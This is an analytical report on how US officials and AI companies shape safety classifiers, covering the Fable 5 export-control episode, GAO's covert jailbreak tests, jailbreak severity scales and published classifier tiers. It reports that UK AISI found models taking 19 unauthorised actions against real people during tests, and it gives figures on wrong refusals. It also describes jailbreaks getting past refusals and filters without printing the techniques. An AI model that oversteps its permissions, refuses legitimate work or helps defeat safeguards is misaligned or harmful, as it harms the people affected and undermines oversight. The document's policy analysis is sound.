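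The missing definitions matter because whoever applies the terms decides what they mean, as with a vague phrase in a classifier's policy. The companies involved could at least ask, but a small developer that wasn't involved would have to guess whether its model counts as state of the art.

Officials have given few reasons for the secrecy. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and a White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Mitchell reports two defences, that publishing the document would raise national security concerns and that it is still evolving. Semafor asked the White House for its reasons and got no reply.

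National security is a good reason to keep the benchmark secret, since developers could train their models to do well or badly on published questions, and attackers might learn from the questions. It is a weaker reason to hide who reviews a model and for how long. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but that he saw none for hiding how the programme works. The possibility that the document may change is a weaker reason still for secrecy. Anthropic published its cybersecurity categories with a warning that it expected to revise them.

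Secrecy may also defeat the framework's purpose. Semafor reported industry concern that companies without a briefing would not volunteer, because they would know too little about what they were agreeing to. Some smaller developers told Nolan they feared customers would come to prefer "government-approved" closed models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency where people can question it. The critics want different amounts of regulation, but all object to rules that only some companies can read.

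Two groups tried to get the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records, with exceptions. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a request in August. He told Mitchell that the agencies involved have no executive privilege (the president's right to withhold some communications) and that final agency decisions are "textbook public records". The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, went to court. By mid-September the government had given it 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

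Pressure to publish the framework grew that month. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted it released, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed that the White House had still not done so. In September the government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy over the group's lawsuit. But by early November the Office of the National Cyber Director had written to the group and declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. There appears to have been no release since.

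### CAISI stops publishing

Days after Trump signed the order, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, linked the order's division of duties to a push by officials to keep AI security work inside the traditional security agencies. In August, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

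The centre got a new director in April who lost the job within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the head of NIST has been filling in. The government renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

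In October the White House planned to bring three of the centre's senior officials under its direct control. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. A White House official cited coordination problems. A senior Commerce Department official said that the commerce secretary had invited both men six months earlier, before the executive order, to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

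Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others told the Associated Press that the change could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which is plausible for an agency this small. An administration in conflict with a company could also want a harsher finding about that company's safeguards. CAISI's staff tested Anthropic's revised classifier for Fable 5 while the company was trying to get the model back on the market.

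When CAISI was publishing its evaluations, outside researchers could compare them with their own results and might notice if the centre's standards changed from one company to the next. They have lost that check just as the centre's staff have moved closer to the president. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more generally that the public should not have to accept claims about such important systems entirely on "institutional faith".

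UK AISI also does sensitive work, but it has continued to report some of what happens in its tests, even when this is awkward for the institute. Nolan describes how, in August 2026, it disclosed that two models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity evaluations. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key safety classifiers.

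### A public test by Congress's own investigators

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested AI safeguards without the companies' help. In spring 2026 its staff covertly tried to get plans for attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, reports that all four gave feasible information in less than 12 hours each, two for an attack using explosives and two for an attack on the electrical grid. Every platform's safeguards reacted, for example by refusing or by suspending an account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. The information was not new, but GAO was concerned that the models had assembled it within hours, when this could otherwise take weeks or months.

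GAO published the purpose of the tests, an outline of its method and a table of what each platform provided. It withheld the details that could help an attacker and did not identify which platform produced which plan. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) adds that Senator Maggie Hassan requested the study, that GAO consulted a bomb squad commander, and that it shared its findings with the companies on request. The companies replied that they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests. GAO's report suggests that a government can keep dangerous details secret and still tell the public what it tested and why.

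The results are weak evidence of how often the safeguards fail. GAO ran one test per platform, and a single success is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as low as 5%. GAO also gave the platforms different scenarios, so the results cannot show which platform is safest. It did not measure wrong refusals.

GAO also used its own definition of failure. UK AISI had tested OpenAI's safeguards against OpenAI's policies, whereas GAO asked whether an answer could help someone carry out an attack and checked with experts that the plan was feasible. GAO's choice of subjects could also influence future policies. Anthropic did not include conventional explosives or firearms in the subjects it listed in June for Fable 5's blocking classifiers, so on Claude, at least, GAO may have bypassed the model's trained refusals rather than a dedicated filter. If a company responds by building a classifier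 for explosives, GAO will have helped choose the classifier's subject, which is the first decision in any policy. GAO's report is public, so anyone who thinks the new filter goes too far will be able to read what prompted it.

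## What happened when the US government forced a classifier to change?

GAO can publish its findings, but companies don't have to act on them. The Commerce Department has more power over companies. In June 2026 it used export controls, which normally keep weapons parts and advanced chips from rival states, to force Claude Fable 5 off the market. It lifted the controls 18 days later, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier. Fable 5's safeguards became stricter, although as far as the public knows, officials wrote none of the new classifier's rules.

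### From release to withdrawal and back

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who says that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that nobody objected.

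Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 that week and found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding on 11 June, during a White House call about another subject. Officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak and said the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models worried him. Axios reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

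Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call that it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified national security threat. The formal order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign staff. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

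Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 again to a list of approved partners. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, probably because the government could control who used it. Anyone could use Fable 5, so its safety depended much more on the classifiers. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

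### The security case and Anthropic's answer

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 gives this fear some support, since it says the model is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 has the same abilities behind safeguards that a broad enough jailbreak could bypass. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none was as capable as Mythos.

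Officials also objected to Anthropic's conduct. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access, but had dismissed the finding as isolated. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

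The government already had little trust in Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan, citing *The Washington Post*, report that the company had added about 50 organisations to a government-approved list of 111 Mythos users and told officials only later. One of the added organisations was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The Amazon report may therefore have prompted the order without being the main reason for it.

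In the Amazon report, Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code that showed how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic responded by testing other models and found that less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration.

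Some outside experts took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the results in the Amazon report were unremarkable, but weaker evidence that the technique was harmless, because someone might have used it to get more out of Fable 5 than Amazon did. To rule that out, testers would have to try the technique on tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but the tests it describes are comparisons with weaker models. The government has not published evidence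 that the technique exposed anything more.

### A stricter filter

Anthropic says it trained the new classifier "working closely with the government". The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user, and the request goes to Opus 4.8 instead. Fable 5 may still answer in a very small fraction of cases, but Anthropic says those answers aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

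CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department treated the original safeguards as inadequate even though its own testers thought highly of them. CAISI had stopped publishing its evaluations by then, so outsiders have only Anthropic's account of what the researchers thought.

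The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how much more often, and the 99% figure covers only the reported technique. Users had complained about overblocking before the change, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on 12 June, cited complaints that its safeguards were "overly broad" as evidence of their strength.

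Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, so programmers can still get an answer, though from a weaker model. But Anthropic's evidence indicates that Opus 4.8 can also find the same vulnerabilities and reproduce the demonstration, so the new classifier probably improves security only slightly.

Bove reports that when the controls ended, Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. AI researchers normally use "alignment" to mean making a model pursue the goals people intend. Alignment with US interests is much broader than cybersecurity and could cover answers about trade or war. However, everything Anthropic has disclosed about the revision concerns hacking, and there is no public evidence that officials asked for changes to political answers.

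### What the state influenced, and what it was promised

Of the six decisions in a classifier policy, the government most clearly influenced how cautious the filter is. The subject did not change, because Fable 5 already had cybersecurity classifiers. The written boundary may not have moved either, since Anthropic describes the behavior in the Amazon report as a borderline case, one of the probably harmless tasks that its safety margin already covered. The response to a flagged request also looks the same, because Fable 5 was already passing blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8.

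The government also gained influence over later changes. In his letter of 30 June, quoted by Spencer Fane, Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and guarantees no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic therefore has a reason to hesitate before relaxing the new classifier, even if it blocks many harmless requests, because another jailbreak could bring the requirement back. Even so, the company relaxed its biology classifier in August.

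Nobody has disclosed who proposed the new classifier, or whether officials supplied examples for it or set a target for how much it should block. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government when Mythos 5 returned. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials had demanded guardrails nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. If officials did demand this, they accepted much less than they had asked for.

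Lutnick's letter records three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane notes that their specific terms remain undisclosed. Anthropic published a more detailed list of its own:

- It will give government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. Anthropic staff will work beside the government's testers.
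- It will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, hand over the safeguards it builds in response for independent testing, and share its threat reports before publication.
- It will set up teams to work on shared government priorities and provide computing power for government testing and research.
- It will help develop a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

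The second promise may affect classifier policy most. If officials test each new safeguard introduced after a serious jailbreak, they can press for changes without another export order.

### Is access to a model an export?

Lutnick imposed the controls through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department sends such letters fairly regularly about semiconductor exports to China, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

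Lutnick cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might serve military intelligence in listed countries, including China and Russia. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the intelligence risk a factual basis. But Lutnick's order covered every foreign person in the world, and the firm knows of no precedent for applying the country-specific regulation that broadly.

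A more basic dispute is whether using a model counts as an export. Under the regulations, a company can "export" technology by releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States. This could plausibly apply to a foreign engineer who handles a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. But an ordinary user only receives answers, and the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009 to 2014, in which the department treated remote use of cloud software as outside its export rules unless technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department did not already have it.

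The department's best reply may be that access gradually gives the technology away, because a foreign laboratory could question a model at length and train a copy on the answers. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. With effort, engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a compiled program, yet the regulations don't treat sharing a compiled program with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

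The essay also discusses law professor Alan Rozenshtein's suggestion that individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build controlled items. This avoids the problem with the weights, because users do receive the answers. But Lutnick's letter targeted the models themselves and did not name any items that their answers would help someone build.

Free speech law raises a further difficulty. EFF, a digital rights group, helped establish that computer code is protected speech by challenging export controls on encryption software in the 1990s. It sees the same free speech problem in restricting access to AI models. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the Anthropic letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

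An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued the US government on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later, which left little for a court to stop. Anthropic had complied with the order within hours. Defying it would have risked criminal penalties, and the company was preparing to go public. For a company in that position, changing a classifier can be much cheaper than months in court, even with a strong case. A government that wants a stricter filter may therefore get one even if its legal authority is weak.

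### OpenAI's staged release

OpenAI limited the release of its next model without a public export order. It showed GPT-5.6 to the government before launch and, at the administration's request, released it on 26 June only to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" toward wider release, according to Mayer Brown. It also said the government reviews were not sustainable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

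In July, after further talks, OpenAI announced a wide release. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "very productive" and that the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision. The White House's description may be legally accurate, but the month before, a rival had lost its main model after failing to satisfy the same administration. The known intervention concerned who could use GPT-5.6 and when. There is no public evidence that officials asked OpenAI to change a classifier.

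The staged release also divided people who usually support the administration on AI. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, warned that the country would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he favours clear regulation but "it's hard to build when there's a moving target" (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*).

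### A severity scale for jailbreaks

In June, officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic outlined one when the controls ended and published a fuller draft after Fable 5 returned, together with its four-tier policy on cybersecurity requests. Anthropic calls it the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS. Four axes contribute to the score:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
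|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

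The sum of the scores gives a level: 0 (none, or "informational"), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the result if it seems to understate the danger, for example when a jailbreak reveals a new critical flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it.

Scoring starts with capability gain, which is how much a jailbreak lets attackers do that they couldn't do already. A jailbreak that scores zero here gets the lowest rating, level 0, even if it is public, easy to use and effective on many tasks. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a common piece of software. A jailbroken model that found the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have given attackers a great deal. If a model found it today, the capability gain would be zero, because every scanner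 already detects it.

### The Amazon report on the scale

If all of Anthropic's evidence about the Amazon report is correct, weaker, publicly available models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one demonstration. The capability gain would then be zero and the scoring would stop, putting the jailbreak at level 0. The listed reasons for raising a level don't seem to apply either. In its June statement, Anthropic described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, and within three weeks it had a classifier that blocked the technique.

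Level 0 calls for far less than a worldwide withdrawal. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirms the severity. It does not say that it would withdraw the model, though it does not rule this out. The order of 12 June had a more drastic result than anything Anthropic specifies for these jailbreaks.

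Anthropic supplied both the evidence and the scale, and wrote the scale after the dispute, so this does not prove that the government overreacted. If the technique had let Fable 5 reliably find flaws that no other available model could find, the capability gain would have been above zero and the other three axes would have counted. The rating depends mainly on how the jailbroken model compares with the tools attackers already have, and whoever runs that comparison largely decides the result.

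### Who drafted it, and who has taken it up

Anthropic wrote the draft with feedback from the government and industry partners, and names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the companies helping to develop the framework. Amazon reported the June jailbreak and owns part of Anthropic, which had to answer for it. Amazon is also helping to write the test for future jailbreaks.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposed a rival test on 26 June, a few days before Anthropic's outline. It would put CAISI and the National Security Agency in charge of receiving reports, reproducing each attack and trying it on models from across the industry. Three of its four axes are close to Anthropic's: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the results are, and how many people could obtain or reproduce it. The fourth is whether the jailbreak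 works for a single answer, a long conversation or an extended task that the model carries out alone. The proposal treats results already available elsewhere as less severe, so the Amazon report might have rated low on danger under this test too. But the proposal has no rule that ends the assessment there, and companies would not grade their own products.

Anthropic's reliance on existing tools has another weakness. The same jailbreak scores lower as ordinary models get better at hacking. This makes sense for a single incident, because blocking one model achieves little if attackers can use another. But if several companies release equally dangerous models with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of any one of them could count as giving attackers no gain.

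Security specialists have long used similar ratings. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for software flaws, and with EPSS and SSVC. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, and SSVC helps an organisation decide how quickly to act. Both tasks are separate from rating severity, and Anthropic's published plans describe a specific response only for the most severe jailbreaks.

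A source familiar with the dispute told Axios that a severity framework might have prevented the export controls. It could have given officials and Anthropic a common test to run before the deadline. But it would not have resolved officials' complaint that Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously, or satisfied the officials who had wanted controls before anyone reported a jailbreak.

In November the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body through which Anthropic had promised to share its nuclear safeguards, proposed a system for rating jailbreaks, modelled on CVSS. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's four axes. The approach has spread beyond Anthropic, but the Forum's version is also a proposal. The US government does not appear to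 have adopted either scale, or to have said what rating would justify taking a model off the market.

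## What does a published classifier policy contain?

Anthropic published its severity scale in the same post as a policy for the classifiers that screen Fable 5's hacking requests. The policy sorts requests into four tiers and gives a reason for each.

| Tier | Anthropic's reason | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | It helps attackers far more than defenders, is openly criminal or could do very great harm | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from antivirus software | Block all |
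| High-risk dual use | Security professionals do it every day, but it imitates a real attack | Penetration testing, writing exploits, escaping from a virtual machine | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to "known good actors" |
| Low-risk dual use | Defenders do it more than attackers | Scanning public systems, testing encryption protocols | Allow many requests but block "a large fraction" |
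| Benign | It offers little or no chance of abuse | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly carry out some of the activities in the prohibited tier, such as testing whether an attack can slip past antivirus software. It still forbids them because they are common in real attacks and could do so much harm. Whether work in the high-risk tier is legitimate depends on who does it and whether they have permission. A hired tester and an intruder can type the same request, so Anthropic blocks both.

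Users can learn least about what to expect in the low-risk tier. A researcher who tests encryption protocols can learn that Anthropic isn't very worried about this work, but not how often Fable 5 will refuse to help. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the model may allow, monitor or block a request depending on the request's tier. The classifiers also block many requests that Anthropic considers fairly safe, so its *Usage Policy* states that a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

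The policy also lists subjects outside the scope of these classifiers:

- fraud and scams that involve no malware
- cheating in games
- web scraping, solving captchas and automated purchasing
- general financial crime, including theft from cryptocurrency wallets

Other classifiers block some of the excluded activities, and Anthropic doesn't consider others harmful, but it doesn't specify which are which. The list is still a useful limit, because people who modify games could cite a published exclusion if the hacking classifier started blocking them.

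All of this describes how Anthropic intends the classifiers to behave. The post does not reproduce their constitution.

### One activity in four tiers

The rules on software vulnerabilities show how the tiers work. Fixing a known flaw or asking about a historical one is benign. Looking for a flaw is low-risk if other models or tools can already find it, but high-risk if other widely available models cannot easily find it. Turning a flaw into a working exploit is also high-risk. The prohibited tier includes what an attacker might do next, such as building the flaw into a worm that spreads by itself, but not finding flaws.

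Anthropic divides the search this way because finding and reporting flaws usually helps defenders more than attackers. The exception, as on the severity scale, is a result that attackers couldn't get elsewhere.

The line between low and high risk therefore depends on other companies' products. If a competitor releases a free model that finds a certain kind of flaw, looking for that kind of flaw becomes low-risk even if Anthropic doesn't change its policy. The search would stay high-risk if the competitor offered the model only to selected customers, because the policy counts only "widely available" models and most attackers couldn't use that one.

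This rule is hard to apply because people who ask Fable 5 to check a program for security problems don't know in advance how obscure those problems are, so their requests don't include that information. The classifier has to estimate it from clues such as the type of software. The later rule for Fable 5.1 allows searches in source code but not in compiled programs, a distinction the classifier can detect. That makes the rule easier to apply, but it follows the original reason less closely, since some flaws in source code are extremely hard to find.

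Anthropic also judges what other models can do. The policy does not specify which models Anthropic compares or how often.

### How the hacking rules changed by autumn

Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* describes how security professionals can apply for weaker safeguards on the company's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. In July, Anthropic offered one level of access, on Opus and Sonnet only. Since October it has offered three: Defense Access for ordinary security teams, Red Team Access for organisations that test defences by attacking them, and Specialized Access for those that test systems such as power grids.

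The page also lists activities that Anthropic forbids at every level, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and extortion. The list does not include hiding from antivirus software, which the July policy prohibited, and Red Team Access covers "offensive tool development". Vetted organisations may therefore be able to use other models for some of what Anthropic prohibited for Fable 5. However, the list is not exhaustive, so an activity missing from it is not necessarily allowed.

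Election interference is on the new list but not in the July policy. Anthropic probably means hacking an election, but it doesn't define the phrase, which could also describe false claims about a candidate. A short definition would keep this security rule from being applied to political speech.

Anthropic also seems to have changed how it treats malware analysis. In July, it classed reverse engineering of malware as benign. In an earlier October version of the help page, it warned that its classifiers might interrupt malware analysis on its generally available models, and the current version lists this work under Defense Access. Anthropic may have moved the activity to a stricter tier, or it may just be acknowledging false positives. A reader can't tell which, partly because the pages cover different sets of models.

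The earlier October version stated that all users could look for vulnerabilities in their own source code. The current version mentions reviewing code but omits that statement. It is dated 6 October but mentions Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic introduced in November, so someone must have edited it after 6 October. Only someone who had saved the old page could find out what changed.

According to the current page, Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government". Officials therefore help to decide who gets an exemption, though this does not show that they helped to write the rules. In the earlier version, Anthropic also said that it takes a more cautious approach to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

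### OpenAI's three levels for biology

OpenAI has published less detail about its biology rules, but more about how well it enforces them. In the safety report for ChatGPT Agent, from July 2025, OpenAI divided biological content into three main levels:

- **Biological weaponization** is help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as evading the checks on orders for synthetic DNA.
- **High-risk dual use** is any "meaningfully uplifting" help with designing, modifying, propagating, stabilising or deploying a self-replicating biological agent, even for a vaccine or medicine.
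- **Low-risk dual use** is general explanation that would not directly enable anyone to do laboratory work.

In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Teran compares OpenAI's scheme to a traffic light. OpenAI blocks red content, usually gives only general answers about yellow content, and lets most green content through. The hard cases lie between yellow and green, where the published definitions are vague. OpenAI does not define "meaningfully uplifting". The term self-replicating biological agent, read literally, includes brewer's yeast, although OpenAI presumably means pathogens.

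OpenAI based the levels on a study, conducted with outside specialists, of the steps by which an attacker might acquire or modify a respiratory virus. It marked a step as critical if an attacker could not easily skip it, different kinds of attacker would need it, and AI could help a great deal with it. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) says that experts on biosecurity, bioweapons and bioterrorism helped shape the company's policies. OpenAI also names CAISI and UK AISI as partners but does not say whether either influenced the rules.

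OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026, contains a newer version. Its examples of dual-use help that the monitors restrict include troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus and improving a way to grow or modify a toxin. Toxins don't replicate, so the high-risk definition from 2025 would not have covered them. The scheme seems to have widened, perhaps because OpenAI now describes its biological and chemical safeguards together, but the company does not explain the change.

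The monitor blocks answers it classifies as high-risk. OpenAI may then watch the account more closely, invite the user to apply for trusted access, or suspend or ban them. It can also apply a stricter boundary to accounts it considers risky, so two people who send the same question may face different rules. OpenAI does not publish its criteria for applying the stricter boundary.

The system card includes an outside test of both kinds of error. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, chose requests that the safeguards should refuse and harmless ones they should allow. GPT-6 Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the first group, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. They also wrongly refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%. Readers can weigh the improvement against the rise in wrong refusals, a trade-off that the Fable 5 hacking policy does not show.

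OpenAI's own test in 2025 was harder because it used jailbreaks that an earlier monitor had missed and cases near the boundary between high and low risk. On this set, the monitor caught 83.8% of the content it should have blocked. OpenAI's rules allowed about 35% of what it flagged.

### Test results without the rules

Anthropic's safeguards report from May 2025 contains many measurements but little detail about what the classifiers block. Anthropic refers throughout to "uses of concern" without listing them. It consulted Deloitte, SecureBio and a Frontier Model Forum workshop about its threat models, but keeps the details of those models internal.

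Without the rules, the results are hard to interpret. The classifiers blocked 64.6% of the questions in WMDP, a public test of knowledge related to dangerous weapons, and 72.3% of those in a virology test. The questions that got through were not necessarily mistakes, because the people who wrote the tests deliberately left out the most dangerous questions and Anthropic did not expect to block everything. Some of the blocked questions may have been ones a virologist should be able to ask.

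The report gives one example of how responding to a jailbreak can increase wrong refusals. When researchers trained a classifier on variations of known attacks, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but wrong refusals on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

Anthropic says it redacted the report to protect company secrets, avoid helping attackers, and hold back unfinished analyses. It rarely says which reason applies to a particular omission, so an outsider can't tell whether a missing definition would help someone build a weapon or only help a competitor.

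### Lists meant for everyone

Meta's Llama Guard is a family of free classifiers that other developers can add to their products. Llama Guard 3, from 2024, has 14 hazard categories. Meta took 13 from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that builds AI benchmarks, and added one for misuse of tools that run code.

Llama Guard's categories are broader and much less detailed than those in the Anthropic and OpenAI schemes. One category covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and powerful explosives. Hacking is one example under non-violent crime, whereas Anthropic has four tiers for it. These categories may be precise enough for a chat service that wants to stop obviously criminal requests, but they would not help a virologist or a penetration tester predict which requests would be refused.

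Llama Guard defines its elections category more precisely, as false information about how elections work, such as the time and place of voting. A developer who wanted to suppress criticism of a candidate would have to change the definition, and anyone could compare the old and new versions.

MLCommons also publishes AILuminate, a test that grades chatbots on 12 categories of hazard. The test can influence filters, because a developer that wants a good grade has a reason to block whatever would count as a failure. MLCommons publishes the category definitions and some practice prompts, but keeps the official test prompts secret, mainly so that developers can't train their systems on the answers.

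### Classifiers that read the policy

A published policy tells readers more about some classifiers than others. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a traditional classifier learns only from labeled examples, not from the policy. Its behavior can therefore differ from the policy in ways nobody intended.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models are available for anyone to download. A developer gives the model a written policy along with each message, and the model reasons about whether the message breaks the rules, so the developer can change the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI uses a similar internal tool in its biology safeguards, and often starts with strict rules after a launch and then adjusts them. Changing rules without retraining makes it easier to correct a bad rule, but also easier to add a new category without anyone outside noticing, so a record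 of policy versions matters more.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with ROOST, a nonprofit that develops open safety tools, recommends that a policy contain instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and does not break the rules, and short examples close to the boundary. If two rules can conflict, the author should state which takes precedence. The guide's sample spam policy is precise: it allows "HeLLo CLICK here FAST" as merely badly formatted, but counts an unrequested advertisement for a sales course as spam. No published policy on weapons or hacking is nearly as precise.

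The model's explanation of its decision may not match the rule it applied. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that the written reasoning can include invented content that does not reflect the policy the developer supplied.

### How wording changes decisions

The user guide advises policy writers to avoid words such as "generally" and "usually", because they can cause false positives. It recommends policies of 400 to 600 tokens, based on early tests, although the model can handle about 10,000. Adding more policies to the same prompt reduces accuracy by a small but meaningful amount.

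OpenAI tested the models on several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model got every policy right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did so 46.3% of the time, and the internal tool 52.2%. A model can have a score this low and still be much more accurate on each policy. In a hypothetical test with five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each policy would get all five right about 47% of the time. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about adding categories to a filter, even when each one is sensible.

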